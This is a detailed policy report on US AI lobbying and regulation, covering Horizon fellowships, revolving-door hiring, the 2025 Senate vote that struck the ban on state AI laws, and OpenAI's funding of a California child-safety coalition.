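Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, repeated the common charge of distraction and added that licensing would protect the leading companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that Congress pays attention to technology so briefly that it might act only once.

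Ethics specialists objected to the arrangement regardless of what the fellows believed. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, argued that fellows shouldn't work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was backing the fellows. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of Open Philanthropy's programme officers sat on Anthropic's board.

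Zwetsloot replied that Horizon pursues no policy goals, does not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks, and does not direct fellows to particular offices. Fellows have audited AI tools for fairness and helped run a free Covid test programme. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it had not been actively involved in choosing or placing fellows. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into his philanthropy. That removes the motive of personal gain, but his philanthropy would still have more to spend if Anthropic did well.

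Levine also denied that strict rules would favour the leading companies, arguing that small developers would not be building systems dangerous enough to need a licence. He and Raji disagreed about where the threshold would fall. A high threshold would exempt newcomers only until they caught up, when they would face costs that the leaders could more easily afford. It is hard to treat Blumenthal's proposal as something both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted, because OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted licensing but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it, saying it "looks like picking winners".

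The critics had better evidence on screening. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy wrote in its description of the fellowship that it would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". It also wrote that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The description predates the controversy, so it was not a response to reporters, and it suggests that the first group of fellows may have leaned towards the funder's concerns. Horizon later dropped the wording.

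Politico established where fellows worked and who paid them, but it did not identify a clause that a fellow wrote or a priority that a senator changed. Offices also choose their fellows, and offices already worried about dangerous AI may be more likely to want a specialist in it. Spokespeople for Blumenthal and Martin Heinrich, another of the senators with a Horizon fellow, insisted that the senators made their own decisions. Researchers could better estimate fellows' influence by comparing offices that interviewed a fellow and got one with offices that interviewed a fellow but did not get one. With so few offices, they could detect only a large effect.

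More recent criticism has focused on chip exports. The Washington Examiner noted that Banks had a Horizon fellow in his office while working on the GAIN AI Act, and that his staff did not say whether the fellow helped with it. Two other fellows' profiles on Horizon's site mention export controls. But many national security conservatives want the same controls for their own reasons, so Banks may not have needed persuading.

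David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025). *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes similar attacks from the administration, which critics consider a distraction from the public's growing concern. Fellows working in Senate offices are unlikely to have caused this distrust, which is shared by millions of people who have never heard of them.

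### Company hiring and the rules that apply

In March 2026 Sacks wrote that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic "as soon as the admin was over". MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, repeated the charge without naming anyone. Some cases fit the charge. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, became Anthropic's head of national security policy. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined the company in 2025 to work on socially beneficial uses of its models rather than on lobbying.

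Anthropic's competitors and their investors recruit from government too. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, worked in the Clinton White House, and Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in 2024 after running the National Security Agency. Meta appointed Joel Kaplan, a former deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush, to lead its global policy work. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, previously worked for the House Financial Services Committee. McCune and Lehane held talks before the launch of Leading the Future.

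People also move from industry into government. Sacks, a venture capitalist, received ethics waivers to work on policy affecting his AI and cryptocurrency investments. The law professor Kathleen Clark told Michigan Public (2025) that these were "sham ethics waivers", while many of Sacks's friends in the technology industry defended him. His charge against Anthropic's recruits fairly describes a risk, but he was influencing policy while he still held investments in the field. Horizon fellows have no comparable stake, though a donor with policy views pays their salaries.

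Companies can also gain access without hiring anyone. Sludge (2026) found in travel disclosures that the Innovative Future Collective, a group with many lobbyists for companies such as OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, had paid for senior congressional aides to visit AI companies in San Francisco, London and other cities. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, co-sponsors a programme for policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to visit AI companies. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the foundation, advises ARI.

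Federal law bars former senators from lobbying Congress for two years after they leave and former House members for one. For one year, senior Senate staff may not lobby the Senate, and senior House staff may not lobby their former office or committee. Senior executive officials face one- or two-year limits on contacting former colleagues and a permanent ban on representing others in specific cases they handled, such as a contract or lawsuit. Lobbyists must register if they make more than one contact for a client and spend at least a fifth of their time on lobbying, provided the money involved exceeds a small threshold. They must also list senior government posts they held in the previous 20 years. These rules cover non-profits as well as companies, but they do not stop a former official from planning strategy while someone else contacts the government. Stewart left the House in September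 2023, so his cooling-off period had ended before he helped found Public First.

### Contacts or expertise?

Economists have tried to work out what clients get when they hire a former insider. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen studied commercial lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress. When a senator left office, the lobbying revenue generated by the senator's former staff fell by 24% on average. The fall was immediate and lasting, and larger if the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees.

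A lobbyist's knowledge of policy and procedure does not change when a senator retires, so the 24% is a reasonable estimate of what clients had been paying for the link to that one senator. The remaining 76% could reflect expertise, but it also includes the lobbyist's other contacts.

In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi studied what lobbyists did when politicians changed committees. Lobbyists tended to follow the politicians they knew to new subjects. If a senator moved from a health committee to a defence committee, for example, a lobbyist who knew the senator would tend to take up defence, whereas one who sold knowledge of health policy would be expected to keep working on health. The economists inferred who knew whom from lobbyists' campaign donations, which are an imperfect guide. They also identified a group of specialists whom politicians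 of the opposing party would listen to. Contacts increased lobbyists' earnings more consistently than expertise did.

ARI's staff illustrate how the first finding might apply to a non-profit. Calidas also worked for Senator Joe Manchin, who left office in January 2025. A commercial lobbyist could have expected to lose revenue when Manchin left. ARI's income comes from donors who share its aims and seldom see its meetings, so it could lose access to an office without losing any money. Carson left the House in 2005, and few of his former colleagues are still there, whereas Stewart served with many current members. If influence depends on contacts, Stewart's should be more useful than Carson's for now.

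The second study suggests a limit on how much contacts can help a group with a single cause. When a senator moves from a technology committee to an agriculture committee, a commercial lobbyist can follow and find new clients there, but ARI would have to stay with AI and get to know the senator's replacement. Specialists whom both parties trust are therefore more valuable to ARI than to a lobbying firm, and Horizon and TechCongress train such specialists.

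Both studies measured what clients paid, so neither shows whether the lobbyists changed a law. Some members of Congress who lost their seats or retired in the November 2026 elections will have former staff working for AI companies or advocacy groups. If those organisations shared their calendars, researchers could count how many meetings these former staff got before and after the members left office in January 2027.

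## The 2025 campaign against a federal ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a provision to President Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The provision was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which is staffed by former officials, had lobbied against the ban, but so had governors, bereaved parents and the audience of Steve Bannon's podcast.

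### The case for a ten-year ban

AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, first proposed the moratorium in 2024. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, raised it at a hearing in May 2025, and the House passed it later that month as part of a 940-page bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill and said on 3 June that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it.

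Congress had no national rules ready to replace the state ones. Colorado had a law against AI discrimination in housing, employment and education, and Utah required companies to disclose when people were dealing with AI. Seventeen Republican governors (2025) wrote that the ban would also block Arkansas's law against sexually explicit AI images of real people. Cruz's committee answered such complaints by saying that "tech-neutral" laws, including those on explicit content, would remain in force.

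Supporters of the ban mostly complained of a "patchwork" of state rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and allied business groups pointed to more than 1,000 AI bills that states and localities had introduced that year. They argued that companies prefer to sell one national product and would design it to comply with the strictest states, so people in states with no AI rules would get the same restricted product. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, a start-up group said small firms could not afford to follow many sets of rules on "a paper-thin budget". Supporters also said that the resulting delays would help China, and that Congress needed time to write a single law.

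The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Only about one in nine passed, but 131 new laws in a year are still a lot for a small company to check. CCIA has also claimed that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption, so nearly all of the saving depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

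### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

Cruz wanted the ban in the budget bill because the Senate can pass such a bill by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. But under the Byrd Rule, everything in the bill must directly concern the budget. A flat ban on state laws would probably have failed that test, as Inside Global Tech's *Senate parliamentarian clears revised state AI enforcement moratorium for reconciliation bill* (2025) explained. Cruz therefore rewrote the ban so that a state would have to comply with it to receive funds from a $42.45 billion federal programme for extending broadband. The bill added $500 million to the programme for AI.

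The parliamentarian, who advises on the Senate's rules, accepted this at first. ARI's Doug Calidas argued that states could lose money from the whole $42 billion (Axios, *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause*, 2025), and the lawyers Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded that a court would most likely read the text that way. Cruz said only the new $500 million was at stake. The parliamentarian reopened her review and cleared the provision on condition that it covered only the new money, Senate Democrats announced (Axios, *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*, 2025). Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was still disputing the wording on 30 June.

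The redraft satisfied the parliamentarian but gave opponents a new argument. Senators from rural states who cared little about AI now had to consider whether their constituents might lose internet access. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), the link to broadband backfired.

Over the last weekend in June, Cruz negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had been the ban's loudest critic in their party. It cut the ban to five years and exempted some state laws protecting children and performers. Musicians were particularly interested in Tennessee's protections for artists against AI imitations. According to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*, critics noticed that states might still be unable to enforce an exempted law if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI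 systems. Advocacy groups told Blackburn's allies and the press that Tennessee could lose the protections she had bargained for.

### An alliance with little else in common

Child-safety groups organised early against the ban. In May, Common Sense Media, which rates films, games and apps for families, led 77 organisations in asking congressional leaders to reject it. Parents whose children had died after online harm made the same appeal. Common Sense Media later worked with OpenAI on a California ballot measure about children and AI. Labour unions and more than 140 civil society groups organised by Demand Progress also opposed the ban, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

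State officials were defending their own powers. In early June, 260 state lawmakers (130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent) wrote to Congress to oppose the ban, according to Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption*. They cited deepfake scams, algorithmic discrimination and job losses. Forty attorneys general had already objected. The 17 governors addressed their letter only to the two Republican leaders in Congress and began by praising Trump's bill.

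Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wrote to Cruz and the state's other US senator, John Cornyn. *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that she told Woolf the ban would undo a child-protection law Texas had just passed, and that the legislature would not meet again for two years. Some religious conservatives had a deeper objection to AI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI attributed it to the belief that God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them.

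AI safety groups therefore had allies who did not need to share their fears. ARI publicised the state lawmakers' letter, and the Future of Life Institute followed the debate closely. Anthropic lobbied against the ban, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised it in the *New York Times*, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. Opposing the ban was inconvenient for Anthropic in the short term because it would have had to obey many of the state laws at issue, although such laws can also burden a company's competitors.

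### Children, states' rights and "amnesty"

Supporters presented the ban as technology policy that would keep American companies efficient and ahead of China. Opponents mostly avoided arguing about efficiency. The conservative lawyer Mike Davis called the ban "AI amnesty" for big technology companies, which made a pause in regulation sound like a pardon. Greene called it a violation of states' rights. Blackburn said it could let the companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives".

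This framing made it easier for Republicans to oppose the provision without opposing Trump or AI. The governors endorsed his goal of American dominance in AI and asked Congress to remove "one small portion" of a bill they otherwise liked. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said everyone in the movement wanted to beat China but had "different prescriptions for doing so".

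Neither the governors' letter nor Blackburn's statement mentions extinction or loss of control. The vote is therefore poor evidence that senators had accepted the safety groups' main argument. The vote still helped those groups, because it left California free to enforce a rule that, from 2026, requires major developers to explain how they would reduce catastrophic risks.

### Polls for and against

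Both sides commissioned polls. A week after the House vote, Common Sense Media published a survey by Echelon Insights in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025). On 25 June, the Institute for Family Studies, a non-profit think tank that studies marriage and family life, published a YouGov survey of people who had voted in 2024 in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025). On the other side, TechNet, a trade association, paid Morning Consult for a poll and announced the results in *76% of Voters Prefer a Single National AI Development Policy*.

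| Sponsor | Sample | Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | 1,022 voters | Putting a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the budget bill | 59% opposed |
| Common Sense Media | 1,022 voters | AI is exciting but risky, and "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade" | 81% agreed |
| Institute for Family Studies | 763 people who voted in 2024 | "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating AI for ten years" | 55% opposed, 18% in favour, 27% not sure |
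| TechNet | 2,065 registered voters | Preferred approach, after hearing options for regulating AI development | 76% chose a single national policy |

The first two rows come from the same survey. Opposition was 22 points lower when the question only described the provision than when respondents heard a statement that included the argument against it. Republicans opposed the provision by a clear margin, 50% to 31%, but that 50% was far below the 78% who agreed with the statement.

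The Institute for Family Studies asked the plainest question of the three. Its poll had a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so chance cannot explain the opponents' 37-point lead. The institute called the opposition "strikingly uniform", but 65% of Kamala Harris voters opposed the ban, compared with only 44% of Trump voters. A third of Trump voters were not sure.

TechNet's result is consistent with the other two because TechNet asked about a national policy, which the budget bill did not contain. A voter could want a single set of rules and still object to suspending state laws before Congress had written the replacement. 73% of Common Sense Media's respondents wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. TechNet also used loaded statements, such as one that a patchwork of state laws would entrench big developers and make it harder for small ones to compete. Its full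 results, the *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document* (2025), show that 69% agreed with that statement.

Each of the three sponsors could quote an accurate figure. In a fairer poll, all respondents would have learned that Congress had no replacement ready, then heard the arguments about both cost and safety. Opposition might have been lower than the 81% Common Sense Media found, but majority support for the ban seems unlikely.

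### The last day

On the morning of Monday 30 June, the ban seemed to have enough votes. In Nguyen's account, *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Davis telephoned Bannon at 8 a.m. and asked for the first hour of his programme. They told listeners to call their senators, and Bannon spoke to Blackburn. That evening she announced that the compromise was "not acceptable", and at about 9 p.m. she and Cantwell filed an amendment to remove the whole provision.

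Nguyen counted three Republican opponents at that point: Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul. With 47 Democrats and their allies, that made 50 of 100 votes, and a tie would not have passed the amendment. Then Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, signed on to it. The ban's supporters hoped Trump would publicly tell Republicans to keep the provision, but he stayed silent. The Senate voted shortly after 4 a.m.

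### Who or what defeated the ban?

Davis said 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. If all those messages went to the 53 Republicans, each received an average of about 170, enough for an office to notice. However, the figure comes from Davis himself, and Blackburn's office disputed the claim that Bannon had persuaded her to leave the deal. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute is a better witness, because he had good reason to claim more credit for his own side but told Nguyen that events had gone basically as Bannon and Davis described.

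The governors probably mattered too. Their 17 states had 32 of the 53 Republican senators, and Bill Lee of Tennessee was among those who signed the letter. But it went out on 27 June, and three days later most Republicans still seemed ready to vote for the ban. The letter may have made it respectable for Republican senators to oppose the ban without being enough to persuade any of them to do so.

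Senate procedure and a tight deadline helped the opponents. The Byrd Rule had pushed Cruz into the argument over broadband. Senators could propose unlimited amendments to a budget bill, so no committee chair could prevent a vote on removing the ban. Republicans wanted to finish by 4 July, which left Cruz little time to negotiate a new deal.

Cruz blamed Blackburn's withdrawal and said the compromise could have "passed easily" if she had stayed. He may well be right, since by Nguyen's count the opponents would have had 50 votes without her, even with Collins. But Blackburn was returning to her earlier position, and critics had given her a specific reason to do so by finding the weakness in the exemptions. I think her earlier position and the critics' argument together mattered more than either the phone calls or her personal judgement.

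### Why 99 to 1 overstates the opposition

Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once it was clear that he had lost. He acknowledged that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. By then, a Republican who favoured the ban gained nothing by defending it and might have faced an advertisement about children at the next election.

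Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the one vote against the amendment, but it is no better as a measure of support. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* explains that he was voting against all amendments on principle. The previous evening's count of about 51 to 49 is a more realistic guide to how senators were divided. Woolf also names Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as a rebel, so the opponents may have had a vote or two more.

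Observers misjudged the fight in the other direction as well. On Monday, when the compromise looked secure, a Transformer writer said that the AI safety movement "keeps losing every single major policy fight" (*Who really won the moratorium fight?*). The ban failed less than a day later, though a change of two votes would have made that verdict look sound.

### Federal attempts since the vote

The ban's supporters tried again within five months and also put money into super PACs for the 2026 elections. In November 2025 the administration pressed Congress to limit state AI laws through the annual defence bill, this time with Trump's open support. NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025) records the attorneys general's objection. Republican governors, including Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Ron DeSantis of Florida, also resisted. Congress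 did not enact a ban.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, reviving Cruz's idea. In March 2026 the White House published a framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Federal Trade Commission followed in July with a proposed statement that federal rules could override state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

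In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would override some state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Within two weeks, 203 legislators from 42 states had objected, according to State Senator Michael Moore's office (*203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, 2026).

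The pair introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the bill, states could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports, but could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing this to "floor preemption", which would leave in force any state law more protective than the federal one.

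### What the states did meanwhile

States kept legislating, but not always towards stricter rules. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026, and its Democratic governor signed it although CCIA had asked for a veto. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, withdrew a bill that would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. He plans to reintroduce it.

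Colorado, by contrast, replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one based on notifying people. It did so in May 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original law but before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The Senate vote had preserved Colorado's right to regulate AI, but it did not prevent companies and federal officials from challenging the state's law.

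### Blocking a law and passing one

The 2025 coalition had to agree only that states should keep their power to regulate AI. Unions could oppose the ban over jobs and governors over federalism, without accepting each other's reasons. To write a federal law, they would also have to agree on who must test which systems, who enforces the rules and which state laws survive.

The 2025 ban is an imperfect test of this difference, because its supporters needed only a simple majority. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won 56 Senate seats in November 2026. They will therefore need at least four Republican votes to reach the usual 60, and Trump could veto whatever they pass.

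Opponents of the ban already disagree about what should replace it. The National Governors Association wants the federal government to oversee national and international risks while states govern how people use AI, PYMNTS reported in *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Fiefia takes a similar view. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, EPIC's Alan Butler called for Congress to pass a national law matching the strongest state protections (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA's Matt Schruers asked for one standard that companies could follow in all 50 states, which a federal floor would not give them. Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's changes by then, and she was considering going ahead without him.

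## A child-safety coalition funded by OpenAI

In May 2025 Common Sense Media led 77 organisations in opposing the federal ban on state AI laws. Eight months later it joined OpenAI in proposing a child-safety law to California's voters, although OpenAI had lobbied against one of Common Sense Media's bills. OpenAI also funded the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, and some of the groups that joined did not know who was funding it.

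### From a veto to a joint ballot measure

The dispute began with AB 1064, a 2025 California bill sponsored by Common Sense Media. It covered companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations and keep up a relationship with the user. The bill would have barred companies from offering minors any such chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or having sexual conversations. More than two dozen organisations supported it, according to Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064*. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October, hours after signing a milder chatbot law, SB 243.

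Californians can bypass their legislature by collecting enough signatures to put a measure on the ballot, and Common Sense Media began this process in the autumn. In December OpenAI filed a rival measure. CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026) found that OpenAI's measure largely repeated SB 243. Under both texts, if voters approved both measures, the one with more "yes" votes would win, so a mild measure with an expensive campaign could have cancelled a strict one. Critics called OpenAI's move manipulative.

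On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) described itself as the author. OpenAI would commit at least $10 million to the campaign, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in The News International's *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot*.

| Proposal | Main content | Fate |
|---|---|---|
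| AB 1064 | No companion chatbots for minors if foreseeably capable of specified harms | Newsom vetoed it, October 2025 |
| OpenAI's measure | A protocol for suicidal users and a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is AI | Merged, January 2026 |
| Joint measure | Age estimation, independent safety audits, no advertising aimed at children, no simulated romance with them | Its backers halted it |
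| SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Risk assessments, crisis protocols, alerts to parents | Newsom signed it, September 2026 |

Common Sense Media lost two of its original demands in the merger: a ban on pupils' smartphones in schools and a measure to keep minors away from chatbots capable of erotic conversation.

The measure would have amended the state constitution, which requires about 875,000 signatures, the figure The News International reported. CalMatters instead reported 546,651, the threshold for an ordinary law. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, objected to putting the rules in the constitution, warning in a statement from his office that they would be too hard to update as the technology changed.

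OpenAI's Chris Lehane spoke openly about what the company gained, telling KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that building trust was "incredibly important for the societal license to be able to operate". Several families were suing OpenAI at the time over suicides and delusions that they blamed on ChatGPT. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said he would use whatever strategy got child-safety rules passed. A bill he backed had just been vetoed, and the deal brought him money and support from a wealthy company that had opposed him.

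### What the invited groups were told

The San Francisco Standard published an investigation of the coalition on 1 April 2026. A summary by Mysterium VPN, a privacy-software company, gives the fullest chronology. Three OpenAI lawyers formed the coalition's political committee on 8 January, the day before the joint announcement. In February, emails to child-safety groups described the ballot measure as "sponsored by Common Sense".

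Many of those groups disliked the measure. EPIC (2026) and other organisations wrote to OpenAI in March asking it to withdraw the measure completely. They argued that its protections were too narrow, that it would limit families' ability to sue, and that a company facing such lawsuits should not write its own rules. By then the backers had put the measure on hold and begun negotiating with the legislature.

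The coalition launched publicly on 17 March. Earlier that month, its organisers had written to child-safety groups again, this time asking them to endorse a list of policies that included age checks and limits on advertising to children. Many of these emails did not make OpenAI's funding clear. Neither the homepage nor the membership page mentioned the company, though the Standard found that OpenAI had "entirely funded" the coalition, according to Gizmodo's *Group pushing age verification requirements for AI turns out to be sneakily*. Some leaders learned of the company's role only after the launch, and at least two groups left.

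The March emails were more misleading than the February ones. Anyone who looked up the ballot measure in February would have found a press release naming OpenAI. The March emails gave a new organisation's name and a list of fairly uncontroversial policies, so recipients had much less reason to search. One anonymous organiser, who didn't want to call it outright lying, told the Standard that "they're sending emails that are pretty misleading".

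Coalition members and an OpenAI executive replied that they were fighting for the country's strictest law on children's safety with AI, according to *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge*. Their reply defended the coalition's purpose, but the organisers had complained about disclosure. Josh Golin of the child-safety group Fairplay learned of OpenAI's involvement in time and declined to join. He wanted parents, advocates and health professionals to decide how to regulate AI, without OpenAI.

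Some coverage went further than the evidence. The organisers complained that OpenAI had funded the coalition they joined, not that it had secretly paid them, but Futurism ran the headline *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work*.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was complaining about hidden backers. In February it asked California's campaign watchdog to investigate Alexander Oldham, who had filed two stricter AI ballot measures and whose stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic. According to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026), Oldham said he had written the measures alone, with help from chatbots, and withdrew them because of "threats and intimidation". Anthropic denied any connection and opposed the measures. OpenAI's request relied on the reasonable principle that voters should know who is behind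 a measure, which also applied to its own coalition.

### The law that replaced the ballot measure

Padilla and two Assembly members returned to the legislature with a bill on the subject. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes it as building on the framework in the halted ballot measure. The bill also included some of what the critics wanted. In the version before the committee on 1 July, children who suffered actual harm could sue for damages, or their parents could sue for them. Public prosecutors could seek up to $15,000 per child for each intentional violation. An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless lawmakers reduced its burdens, while Encode and others wanted it stronger.

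OpenAI broke with those trade associations and publicly supported the final bill, which Newsom signed on 10 September. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) treats this as a change in how the company handles state regulation. OpenAI still had its own interests, however. In a letter to Newsom about the bill, it praised ChatGPT's memory as a way to apply safeguards to teenagers consistently, whereas the July version would have switched off long-term memory for children unless a parent agreed.

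The coalition's contribution to the law is hard to judge. Newsom had promised a new bill when he vetoed AB 1064, and the Senate passed SB 1119 by 39 votes to 0, so California would probably have acted without the coalition. The threat of a ballot measure may have hurried the legislature, and the measure's text may have given it a draft. But Common Sense Media had posed that threat before it received any money from OpenAI for the campaign.

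Common Sense Media has criticised OpenAI despite their partnership. In May it launched a Youth AI Safety Institute with an annual budget of $20 million. *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools* (Duffy, 2026) lists the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic and Pinterest among the backers and reports that funders have no say in the research. In October the institute rated ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk" after testing it with more than 4,000 prompts. Testers posed as teenagers and talked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, yet only a handful of alerts reached the accounts registered to parents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). OpenAI replied that most of the testing might have ended before its parental controls were fully active.

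One harsh report is better evidence of independence than a promise from the funders, though the funders may still get gentler treatment elsewhere. Adam's Law takes effect in July 2027, so as of December 2026 nobody had tested whether it protects children.

### Does the coalition count as astroturfing?

Few voters can judge whether a rule on age estimation is strict or full of loopholes, so many go by who proposed it. If OpenAI proposes a rule for chatbots, people may suspect that it chose an easy one, but the same rule sounds more trustworthy coming from parents. A coalition also makes support look broader, because lawmakers see a list of organisations instead of the one company that paid to assemble them. Child safety suits this approach because it appeals to people across the political spectrum.

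None of this requires deception. Companies and charities sometimes want the same law, and a charity's endorsement is informative if its staff have read the proposal and know who wrote it. Astroturfing means organising and paying for a campaign while making it look like the independent work of citizens or community groups. A company-funded campaign is therefore astroturfing only if the audience gets a false impression of where it came from.

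The January ballot campaign was not astroturfing by this definition, because both organisations put their names on it. The March coalition comes much closer, because OpenAI's lawyers had created its committee, OpenAI supplied all its money, and its name and website suggested a parents' movement. NBC Bay Area's report, as summarised in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, described OpenAI as "joining forces with" the coalition, as though the group had existed without the company. However, the members were real organisations with real concerns, and newspapers had already reported OpenAI's $10 million pledge. Recruiting groups that did not know about the funding was astroturfing, even though many of them already favoured the policies.

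The American Edge Project, a non-profit founded in 2019, is a plainer case. CNBC reported in 2023 that Facebook, now Meta, gave it $4 million in its first months and another $34 million by early 2021. The project opposed new competition rules for large technology companies. It paid for opinion columns in local newspapers under the names of local business people, which *The Washington Post* described as an attempt to create the impression of a grassroots reaction. In 2024 it turned to AI. Its advertisement during a presidential debate featured the founder of a small company calling for American leadership. The competition bills failed, but most bills do, so their failure is weak evidence about what the columns achieved.

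Advocacy groups can also pay to reach people through an online creator they trust. ControlAI did this openly when it sponsored an episode of SciShow. Groups on any side of the AI debate can buy such access, and the disclosure rules are patchy. Federal consumer rules require creators to disclose when a company pays them to promote a product, but the Federal Election Commission does not require a similar label on political posts. A paid video about an AI bill that mentions no product or candidate may fall outside both sets of rules. Even when a video is clearly labelled, viewers learn only which group paid for it and would have to look up who funds that group.

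### What happens when people learn who paid

In a medical experiment on disclosure, *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson, Myers and colleagues (2012) sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. They randomly varied whether each summary named no funder, a drug company or the US National Institutes of Health. Compared with naming no funder, naming a company lowered the odds that doctors would be more willing to prescribe the drug by 32% (odds ratio 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.94).

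If half the doctors would be willing to prescribe when they saw no funder, the odds would be 1 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.68 gives 0.68 to 1, or about 40% (0.68 / 1.68). Disclosure would therefore lower the share of willing doctors by about 10 percentage points, with a range of 2 to 17.

Doctors gave lower ratings to both rigorous and weak trials when a company had funded them. If voters react the same way, disclosing OpenAI's role would reduce support for a child-safety rule whether the rule was good or bad. Even a sincere company would therefore have a motive to avoid publicising its role.

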